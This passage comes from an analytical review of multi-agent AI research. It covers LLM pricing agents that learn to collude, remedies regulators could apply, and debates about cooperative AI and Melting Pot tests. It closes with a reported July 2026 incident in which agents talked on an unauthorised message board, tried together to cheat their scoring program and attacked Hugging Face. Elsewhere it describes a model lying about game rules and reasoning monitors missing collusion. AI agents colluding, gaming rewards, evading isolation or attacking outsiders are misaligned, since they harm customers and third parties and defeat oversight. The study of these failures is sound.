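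The third rival charges the monopoly price but, from the third period on, cuts it by 10 to 25 per cent in about half of the periods. Against this rival, the model learned to copy the last price it had seen. Copying is quickly profitable because the rival usually returns to the monopoly price after a cut, so the model has the lower price for a period. Nobody rewarded the model for sustaining a cartel, but when it played against a copy of itself, each matched the other's cuts and undercutting was no longer profitable.

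A regulator could not tell the second pair from the third from their sales records, because both charged $2.00 in nearly every period and made the same profit. Checking whether one firm's price followed the other's last price would not help either, since no such link can be measured when prices never change. The difference matters for the remedy, because the pair trained on tit-for-tat would be vulnerable to the first firm that tried a lower price, while a firm that tried this against a price-copier would lose money and probably stop.

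### How firmly the copies enforce

Only four of the nine models trained against the cheater enforced high prices when paired with their copies. Two others and their copies undercut each other until prices collapsed. The remaining three kept prices high with their copies, but their responses to a price cut still left the cut profitable.

The reason is that when two firms each copy the other's last price, a price cut passes back and forth between them. Suppose both charge $2.00 and the first drops to $1.80. In the next period, the second charges $1.80 while the first returns to $2.00, and they keep swapping after that. The first firm gains 0.395 in each period when it is cheaper and loses 0.434 in each period when it is more expensive. With a discount factor of 0.95, it loses 0.18 over an unlimited future. But Tran and Yu's test lasts nine periods, and the first firm is cheaper in five of them,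 so it gains 0.20. In the four enforcing pairs, both firms usually ended up at the lower price instead, which made the cut unprofitable within nine periods. The count of four in nine therefore depends partly on how long the test runs.

Small price cuts were profitable even in the first of the enforcing pairs. Because $2.00 is above the monopoly price, a 5 per cent cut brings in enough extra sales to be profitable even if the other firm copies it. A 20 per cent cut, however, lost the firm that made it more than a period's competitive profit. Such a pair would probably drift towards lower prices if either firm kept learning.

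Other models and training methods gave mixed results. With proximal policy optimisation instead of GRPO, the agents enforced high prices in all three runs, though in one run they did so only narrowly, and not when the researchers repeated the test. Among larger Qwen models and a small Llama model, three of nine pairs did so. Several small models can therefore learn to match price cuts, but whether this sustains a cartel varies from run to run.

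### The price war that no language model found

None of these models discovered that they could stop the rival from cheating for ten periods by answering a cheat with a price at least 10 cents below both the cheat and the competitive price. Such a price war cost 27 per cent of a period's competitive profit. Over a game, however, holding the monopoly price and answering every cheat with a price war would have earned 15 per cent more than ignoring the cheats, while matching them would have earned 9 per cent more.

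The models almost never responded to a cheat with a price war. Each of the nine runs produced between 5 and 23 wars in about 40,000 responses to cheating. Matching only requires the model to repeat a number from its prompt, but the price for a war appeared nowhere in the prompt. The delay in the reward was not the obstacle, since Tran and Yu calculated that a war early in a game would have raised the model's later rewards by about a full period's competitive profit, enough for training to reinforce it strongly.

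Larger language models were no more likely to try a price war. Before any training on the task, four Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters started 2 price wars in 31,543 answers. Q-learners try every price at random during training, and 49 of 50 learned to wage a price war, but they needed about 30 times as much experience as the language models had. When Q-learners had an amount closer to that of the language models, 1 of 50 learned to do so.

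When Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the model's answers with a price war and rewarded the model as if it had chosen the war itself, it learned to wage price wars in all four runs. In three runs, it did so mainly in situations like those where the researchers had forced a war, such as after a cut from the monopoly price. Copies of the model from the fourth run responded to cuts of every size with a price war, and every cut tested lost money.

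This kind of punishment can also destroy a cartel, so learning it doesn't guarantee high prices. In another run, with 3 forced wars per 100 answers, the copies gradually undercut each other and fell into a war in all 40 test sessions, mostly ending at a price of zero. A developer also can't assume that a model which has never punished anyone is unable to learn to, since it probably would with better exploration in training.

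### Traders who hold back

Traders with private information can gain by ordering less, much as sellers can by charging more. Tran and Yu used a market model that the economist Albert Kyle described in 1985. In each period, two traders learn what an asset is worth and place their orders, while other people trade at random. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price in proportion to it, so large orders move the price against the traders. With a standard amount of random trading, each trader orders 0.71 units per unit of value at the competitive equilibrium. In a cartel, each would order 0.53 units and earn an eighth more. A trader deviates from the cartel by ordering more than its share.

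In self-play, Qwen3-0.6B learned to place an order equal to the asset's value. With twice the standard amount of random trading, the competitive order doubled to 1.41 times the asset's value and the cartel order to 1.06 times, so the model's order looked like a cartel's and earned 1.15 times the competitive profit. But the model traded the same way when it was alone in the market, and when one copy was forced to place a larger order, the other did not respond. With the standard amount of random trading, an order equal to the asset's value is larger than the competitive order, and a pair that learned to trade this way under those conditions earned only 30 per cent of the competitive profit.

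Q-learners also traded too little, moving 86 per cent of the way from the competitive order to the cartel's. Again there was no punishment. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji had traced this kind of restraint to a flaw in learning. Sometimes random trading makes a large order do badly, and the program lowers its estimate of that order's value, stops placing it and so never corrects the estimate. Programs that ignored future profit held back even more, although the threat of punishment could not affect their choices. The restraint disappeared when the programs updated their estimates for every possible order after each period, including orders they had not placed. The right remedy was therefore to change the learning rule rather than to use antitrust enforcement.

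### What models write and what they do

Tran and Yu also audited models that were given instructions but not trained on the market. In 140 tests of such traders, the other trader's response was significantly above zero in only two, about as many as expected by chance. Of the nine pricing models prompted this way, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at high reasoning effort, punished price cuts. It matched a 10 per cent cut in full, and one copy wrote in its plan to "match the cut immediately next round". However, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

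In one of those two sessions, both firms had settled at $1.81. The researchers restored the session with the same history and written plans, but one sentence in the instructions now told the model that only current profit counted. The model then followed cuts by 0.40, about what a best response would do. Since that sentence switched off the punishment, a regulator could look for it in a firm's instructions, and a firm could remove it.

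Written reasoning is less reliable evidence. Other models also wrote about price wars, in up to 16 per cent of their responses under Tran and Yu's own instructions, but never waged one. When Qwen3-8B traders could send messages, about four in five of the messages tested proposed acting together, but no trader responded to a deviation. Monitoring written reasoning can also fail to detect real collusion, as Lee and Park (2026), whom Tran and Yu cite, found with pricing models.

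### Mixing different agents

Real competitors are unlikely to use identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters in the same market, using versions of DeepSeek-R1. The instructions gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and myopic agents a discount factor of 0. Each game ended after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if prices converged, meaning that they stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds. The table shows averages over ten games.

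| Pair | Price | Above competitive price | Rounds to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient models | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two myopic models | $1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one myopic | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Only one sees the other's past prices | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Large and small model, both patient | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Patient model and fixed Q-learner | $1.51 | 2% | Did not converge |
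| Patient model and Q-learner still learning | $1.58 | 8% | Did not converge |

Theory predicts the effects of patience and information. A myopic firm always undercuts, whatever its rival threatens. A firm that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably punish a cut. In Keppo and colleagues' model, the patience a firm needs depends on the probability ρ that its rival detects a cut. With the profits given above for a cut from the monopoly price to $1.66, the discount factor must be at least

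0.0745 / (0.0745 + 0.1145ρ)

where 0.0745 is the one-period gain from undercutting and 0.1145 is what a firm loses per period when prices fall to the competitive level. If the rival always notices, the threshold is 0.39. If it notices one cut in ten, the threshold is 0.87. Keppo and colleagues see their result as support for the reasoning behind the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which targeted the sharing of information between competitors. Tran and Yu's price-copiers suggest the same remedy, since a model can't copy a price that it doesn't see. It would do nothing about a fixed markup.

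The pairs with a Q-learner never converged. Keppo and colleagues argue that the language model used stable prices to signal cooperation, but the Q-learner couldn't interpret the signal. They suggest that regulators could encourage competitors to use different kinds of algorithm. They cite some supporting evidence from real markets by Assad and colleagues (2024), who found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted them.

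But the experiment doesn't show whether coordination failed because the algorithms differed or because the agents hadn't trained together. The Q-learner had trained with another Q-learner, so it may have failed with the language model for the same reason that separately trained Hanabi agents fail together. Pairing Q-learners from different training runs would show whether an unfamiliar partner of the same type is enough to break coordination. The table also exaggerates how far prices fell, because it gives the lower of the two final prices for pairs that didn't converge.

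Customers also paid less with four or five firms than with two, but competition alone would have caused part of that fall. Three patient models charged 36 per cent more than the competitive price for two firms, while four charged 11 per cent more and five charged 3 per cent more. However, the competitive price itself falls as firms are added. If the other settings stayed the same, it is about $1.37 with three firms, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. Measured against those prices, the models charged about 46, 23 and 15 per cent too much. The markup with four firms was no smaller than with two, and none of the groups came close to competitive pricing.

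The advantage of mixed pairs was also smaller with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Two patient copies charged $2.31. The price was $2.00 when one copy was myopic and $2.09 when only one could see its rival's past prices, so both mixed pairs still charged more than a monopoly would. At $2.31, each firm earns only about 7 per cent more than under competition, compared with 51 per cent more at the monopoly price. These agents harmed customers without earning the firms much more, which looks more like misjudgement than a successful cartel.

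Keppo and colleagues argue for judging collusion by prices, because high prices harm consumers and nobody can fully explain how a language model decides. Their comparison with myopic pairs is also useful, since only patient DeepSeek models kept prices high together. But the experiment included no forced price cuts, so it does not show whether the patient pairs would have punished one. The game also ended as soon as prices had matched for 100 rounds, so it is unknown whether those prices would have lasted.

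### Warnings, damages and new competitors

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues did this with two patient copies of GPT-5-mini, the price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost. Each firm then earned about a tenth of the competitive profit, so no firm would want to give its agent that instruction. A regulator that required the instruction would have trouble checking whether firms had given it.

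Garra tested a warning and two other remedies with DeepSeek-V3.1. Without any remedy, the instructions that had led GPT-4 to the highest prices produced prices above the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs, but above the monopoly level in only about 5 per cent. With the other instructions, the average price was slightly below the competitive level. High prices were therefore a milder problem than in the original experiment. The warning reduced them but did not eliminate them.

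The second remedy charged the firms expected damages that grew with the harm from high prices. It follows a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which damages change the price a cartel eventually settles on but a fixed fine doesn't. If a court catches overcharging 20% of the time, for example, and awards three times the overcharge, a firm expects to pay back 60 cents of every dollar it overcharges. With these damages, Garra's agents charged close to the competitive price under the instructions that had raised prices, and the difference between the two sets of instructions was no longer statistically significant.

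Because damages depend on the price itself, they can discourage a harmful habit as well as an enforced cartel. But to calculate them, a court must know what the competitive price would have been. That price is known in a simulation, but in a real market it is often the main point in dispute. Damages would also punish a firm whose agent had merely misread its market, which a legislator might want to treat differently.

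Garra's third remedy, adding a competitor that set its prices at random, lowered prices the most, to below the competitive level for a market with such a competitor. But someone would have to run that firm and bear its losses. The result also doesn't show what would happen after the firm left, or whether the two original agents would have learned to wait for it to leave.

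## Whether better strategists make groups of agents safer

A pricing agent that learns to match its rival's price cuts has become a better strategist, and its customers may pay more as a result. In a social dilemma, the same habit of reciprocating lets two agents keep an agreement that benefits both. Research that makes agents better strategists could therefore make groups of them safer or more dangerous. The researchers who argue for this research have also stated most of the objections to it.

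### The case for cooperative skill

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argue in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that AI research has mostly focused on making individual agents more intelligent, and should now also address how groups solve problems together. They want AI that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. To do this, agents need to understand each other, communicate, make commitments that others can believe, and have institutions such as norms and laws.

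One example is a self-driving car that needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. A car in one of those lanes would make room, but only if the self-driving car will keep moving across instead of staying in that lane. If the self-driving car can make a believable promise to do so, it gets across with little inconvenience to the other car; otherwise, it stays where it is.

Some results from games support the view that better strategists make groups of agents safer. In the game of chicken, two LOLA agents usually crashed because each wrongly expected the other to give way. A more accurate model of the other agent could have prevented most of those crashes. Language models trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with copies of themselves in most runs, and greedy partners gained little from them.

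Games also expose failures before anyone deploys the agents. In one case, a small model learned to lie to a larger one about the rules of rock-paper-scissors, which did no harm because they were playing for imaginary coins. Hammond and colleagues list seven factors that contribute to multi-agent failures, including unequal information, selection pressures, and problems of commitment and trust, and testing a single agent would miss most of them.

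### How the same skills do harm

Dafoe and colleagues concede that many cooperative skills may also help with coercion. An agent that understands what its partner needs also knows the partner's weaknesses. If other agents believe its messages, it can use them to deceive, and if it can make binding commitments, it can make threats as well as promises. It may also be hard to train cooperative skills without coercive ones, since punishment often sustains cooperation and rivalry between groups has been one of the main causes of cooperation.

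Cooperation benefits the agents who cooperate but may harm everyone else. For example, reputation systems help criminals trust each other, and bidders who work together can cheat a seller.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda that Jesse Clifton wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020, looks for ways to prevent conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform society. The Center works to reduce the risk of suffering on a cosmic scale, and believes that threats by powerful AI agents, or by people using AI, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. It still argues that designing powerful systems to be more cooperative would be valuable for everyone who cares about the long-run future. These positions are consistent if being cooperative means more than being a good strategist, since an agent can predict others very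 well and still prefer threats to bargains.

Dafoe and colleagues answer the objection by hypothesizing that large gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm if many agents share them. They argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both improve, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They also argue that, historically, larger and more inclusive groups have tended to do better than small parasitic ones.

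It matters a great deal whether many agents share the strategic skill. In the prisoner's dilemma, two M-FOS agents cooperated with each other, but one paired with a naive learner exploited it. Companies will release agents of very different ability, and people will have to deal with all of them.

The claim that coercive skills cancel out is also weaker when threats are destructive. Dafoe and colleagues note that nuclear weapons have not led to more destruction, because leaders who have them restrain themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites the Cold War as a prime example of the danger of threats. Both can be right, because a rare disaster can outweigh many avoided conflicts. Suppose that without deterrence there is a 50 per cent chance of a conflict that does 1 unit of harm, so the expected harm is 0.5. If deterrence cuts that chance to 5 per cent but adds a 1 per cent chance of a war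 that does 100 units of harm, the expected harm rises to 1.05, even though deterrence would seem to have worked in most possible histories.

### Do commitment and verification favour cooperation?

Another answer is to develop only skills that help cooperation more than coercion. Dafoe and colleagues suggest joint commitments, such as contracts, and hardware that can verify what an agent has observed.

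A simple example supports the suggestion about contracts. Suppose agent A can destroy something worth 2 to agent B, but would lose 1 by doing so. If A can't bind itself, B can ignore the threat, because carrying it out would only hurt A. If A can bind itself to destroy the thing unless B pays 1.5, B's best response is to pay. But if both agents must sign any commitment, B won't sign this one and can still ignore the threat.

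This protection disappears if A can also make commitments alone. A can then commit to causing the damage unless B signs, and use the contract to collect the payment. Developers would have to limit one-sided commitments as well as provide contracts. That would be difficult, because an agent can commit itself just by running a program that it can't change later.

Contracts and verification favour cooperation over coercion, but they don't protect people outside the agreement. In the two-firm market from the previous section, both firms would sign a contract to charge the monopoly price, and customers would pay 31 per cent more. Firms that can check each other's prices also find it easier to keep them high.

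Dafoe and colleagues also suggest that skill at "cheap talk", meaning non-binding messages that don't directly change anyone's reward, may favour cooperation, because an agent can ignore messages that don't help it. This assumes that the agent notices when it is losing. GPT-OSS-120B kept accepting a false claim about the rules as its reward fell. Its weights were frozen, so it couldn't learn to stop.

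### What games leave out

The agents in these experiments receive an exact reward, but a deployed agent usually acts for a person whose wishes it has to infer. Games also have rules that players can't change, whereas an agent with access to a computer network may be able to open a new channel to other agents or tamper with the program that scores it.

Simulated games are also fast. Ataraxos could play millions of games of Stratego in a week, whereas a Q-learner setting prices in a real market might need centuries to learn. Developers therefore have to train agents against simulated partners, which may behave differently from real ones.

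Most of the experiments have only two players, but a policy that is harmless in one agent can be disastrous in many. For example, a hundred copies of an agent that takes too much from a shared resource could use the resource up, even though a single copy may make no difference.

Games are better at revealing a failure than at ruling one out. If agents learn to deceive in a simple game, developers know that the training method can produce deception. Cooperation in the same game doesn't show that the agents are safe, because they may still fail with new partners, more players or a wider choice of actions.

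### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot, a set of over 80 tests that DeepMind researchers released in 2021, deals with some of these limits. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes how developers train agents in small simulated worlds, then place those agents among a "background population" they have never met. The tests have 2 to 16 players, and the agents have to discover the rules for themselves.

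In some tests, the new agents are the majority, to see whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In others, they are the minority and have to fit in with the group's conventions. In a third kind, every player is a copy of one agent, to see what happens if everyone behaves that way. The score is the average reward of the agents under test, excluding the background players.

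Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often did worse with unfamiliar agents than those trained to maximise their own reward. Piche and colleagues later saw a similar weakness in language models trained on a combined score. These models kept cooperating with partners that exploited them.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition based on these tests. The organisers wanted agents that achieve their goals in ways that also promote everyone's welfare. In the final, agents from 23 teams faced 51 new tests in four worlds, and eight teams beat the best earlier result. The winning team wrote separate rules for each world, including a way to tell its own agents from strangers, instead of training its agents. Trivedi and colleagues think this approach worked because the worlds had simple rules, and that trained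 agents might have done better in more complicated ones.

The top teams' agents often left the background players with low rewards, especially if they followed hand-written rules. In one game, two agents from the same team killed the only background player and then shared the territory.

The scoring encouraged players to remove one another. Suppose three players share territory worth 9, so each receives 3. If two of them remove the third, each survivor receives 4.5, and the team's score rises by half. Even if the fight destroys territory worth 2, the survivors receive 3.5 each, so the team's score still rises even though total welfare falls from 9 to 7.

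Leibo and colleagues had proposed measuring what happens to the background players too, but the contest ranked teams only on their own agents' rewards. Trivedi and colleagues now recommend using several measures of welfare. They also regret averaging scores over the four worlds, because the top two teams did very well in a few and very badly in others.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, asked whether high scores came from social skill at all. The organisers had labelled each test with the skills it required, such as reciprocity or following conventions, and the paper used seven of these labels in a statistical model. For each skill, the model estimates an entry's chance of success when a test requires it. When a test doesn't require the skill, the model uses a single "base chance" for that entry. It multiplies the seven numbers to predict the score.

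The high-scoring entries stood out for doing well when the tests made no social demands. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity, following conventions or dealing with newcomers. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in situations where cooperation wasn't beneficial.

The model gives the base chance a lot of weight because it multiplies by the base chance once for every skill that a test doesn't demand. On a test that demands only one skill, an entry with a base chance of 0.95 and an ability of 0.6 gets a predicted score of 0.95⁶ × 0.6 = 0.44, slightly more than the 0.43 for an entry with a base chance of 0.9 and an ability of 0.8. A high base chance may also reflect general competence, as Tešić and colleagues acknowledge. The model's skill estimates are uncertain because few tests demanded some of the skills and the model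 ignores differences between the four worlds. But its results agree with the more direct evidence that winning teams did well at the expense of strangers.

A later contest replaced the small trained networks with agents based on language models, which interact in a text-based simulation called Concordia. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that some agents did well in particular situations, but few did well across different settings and partners. Newer models may generalise better. The agents that adapted best tended to be good at persuasion, following norms and adjusting to others. Persuasion can lead to fair agreements, but it can also be used to manipulate, so a high-scoring agent would need a separate check on how it persuaded its partners.

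### The July 2026 incident

None of these tests covers what happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running many agents on separate tasks in a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

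Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they worked together to find a general way to cheat the program that scored them. They believed the program would check how they had found their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

The agents showed many of the skills that Dafoe and colleagues hope for. They divided up the work, followed coordinators and developed shared signals for pausing or vetoing an action. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. METR found that the agents joined in because they thought the group's research would be useful and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. The harm fell on outsiders, as it does with a price cartel.

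New arrivals joined the attack quickly. Melting Pot's minority tests reward agents for adopting the conventions of the group they enter, and on the message board the same willingness to conform spread the harmful behaviour. One agent recognised that it shouldn't attack a real company and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission, although agents can ignore such cheap talk. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

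OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) links the incident to multi-agent training, in which OpenAI teaches some agents to delegate work and communicate on a shared task. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began when agents generalised from this training. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, quotes the company's technical report as saying that the main model was trained to advance "persistence and multiagent collaboration". METR did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or check OpenAI's account.

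OpenAI's explanation is plausible but unproven. Its monitoring showed that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Agents may have carried over a habit from collaborative tasks, or sharing answers may have earned them higher rewards. OpenAI says the communication often began when agents found a note that another agent had left for itself, which fits either explanation. Training two otherwise identical models, one with collaborative tasks and one without, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

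Even if OpenAI is right, the training it describes taught agents to work together on a common task, so the incident is not evidence that training on poker or the prisoner's dilemma makes agents dangerous. It does suggest that agents trained to cooperate may also do so in situations where developers don't want them to, which a game with a fixed set of partners can't reveal.

The agents' behaviour depended on their surroundings as well as their skills. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. The company is also building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop safely when a task is impossible. It will need to test the trained models with unfamiliar peers and new kinds of request, because KataGo learned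 to stop the ring attacks it trained on but still lost to new versions of them.
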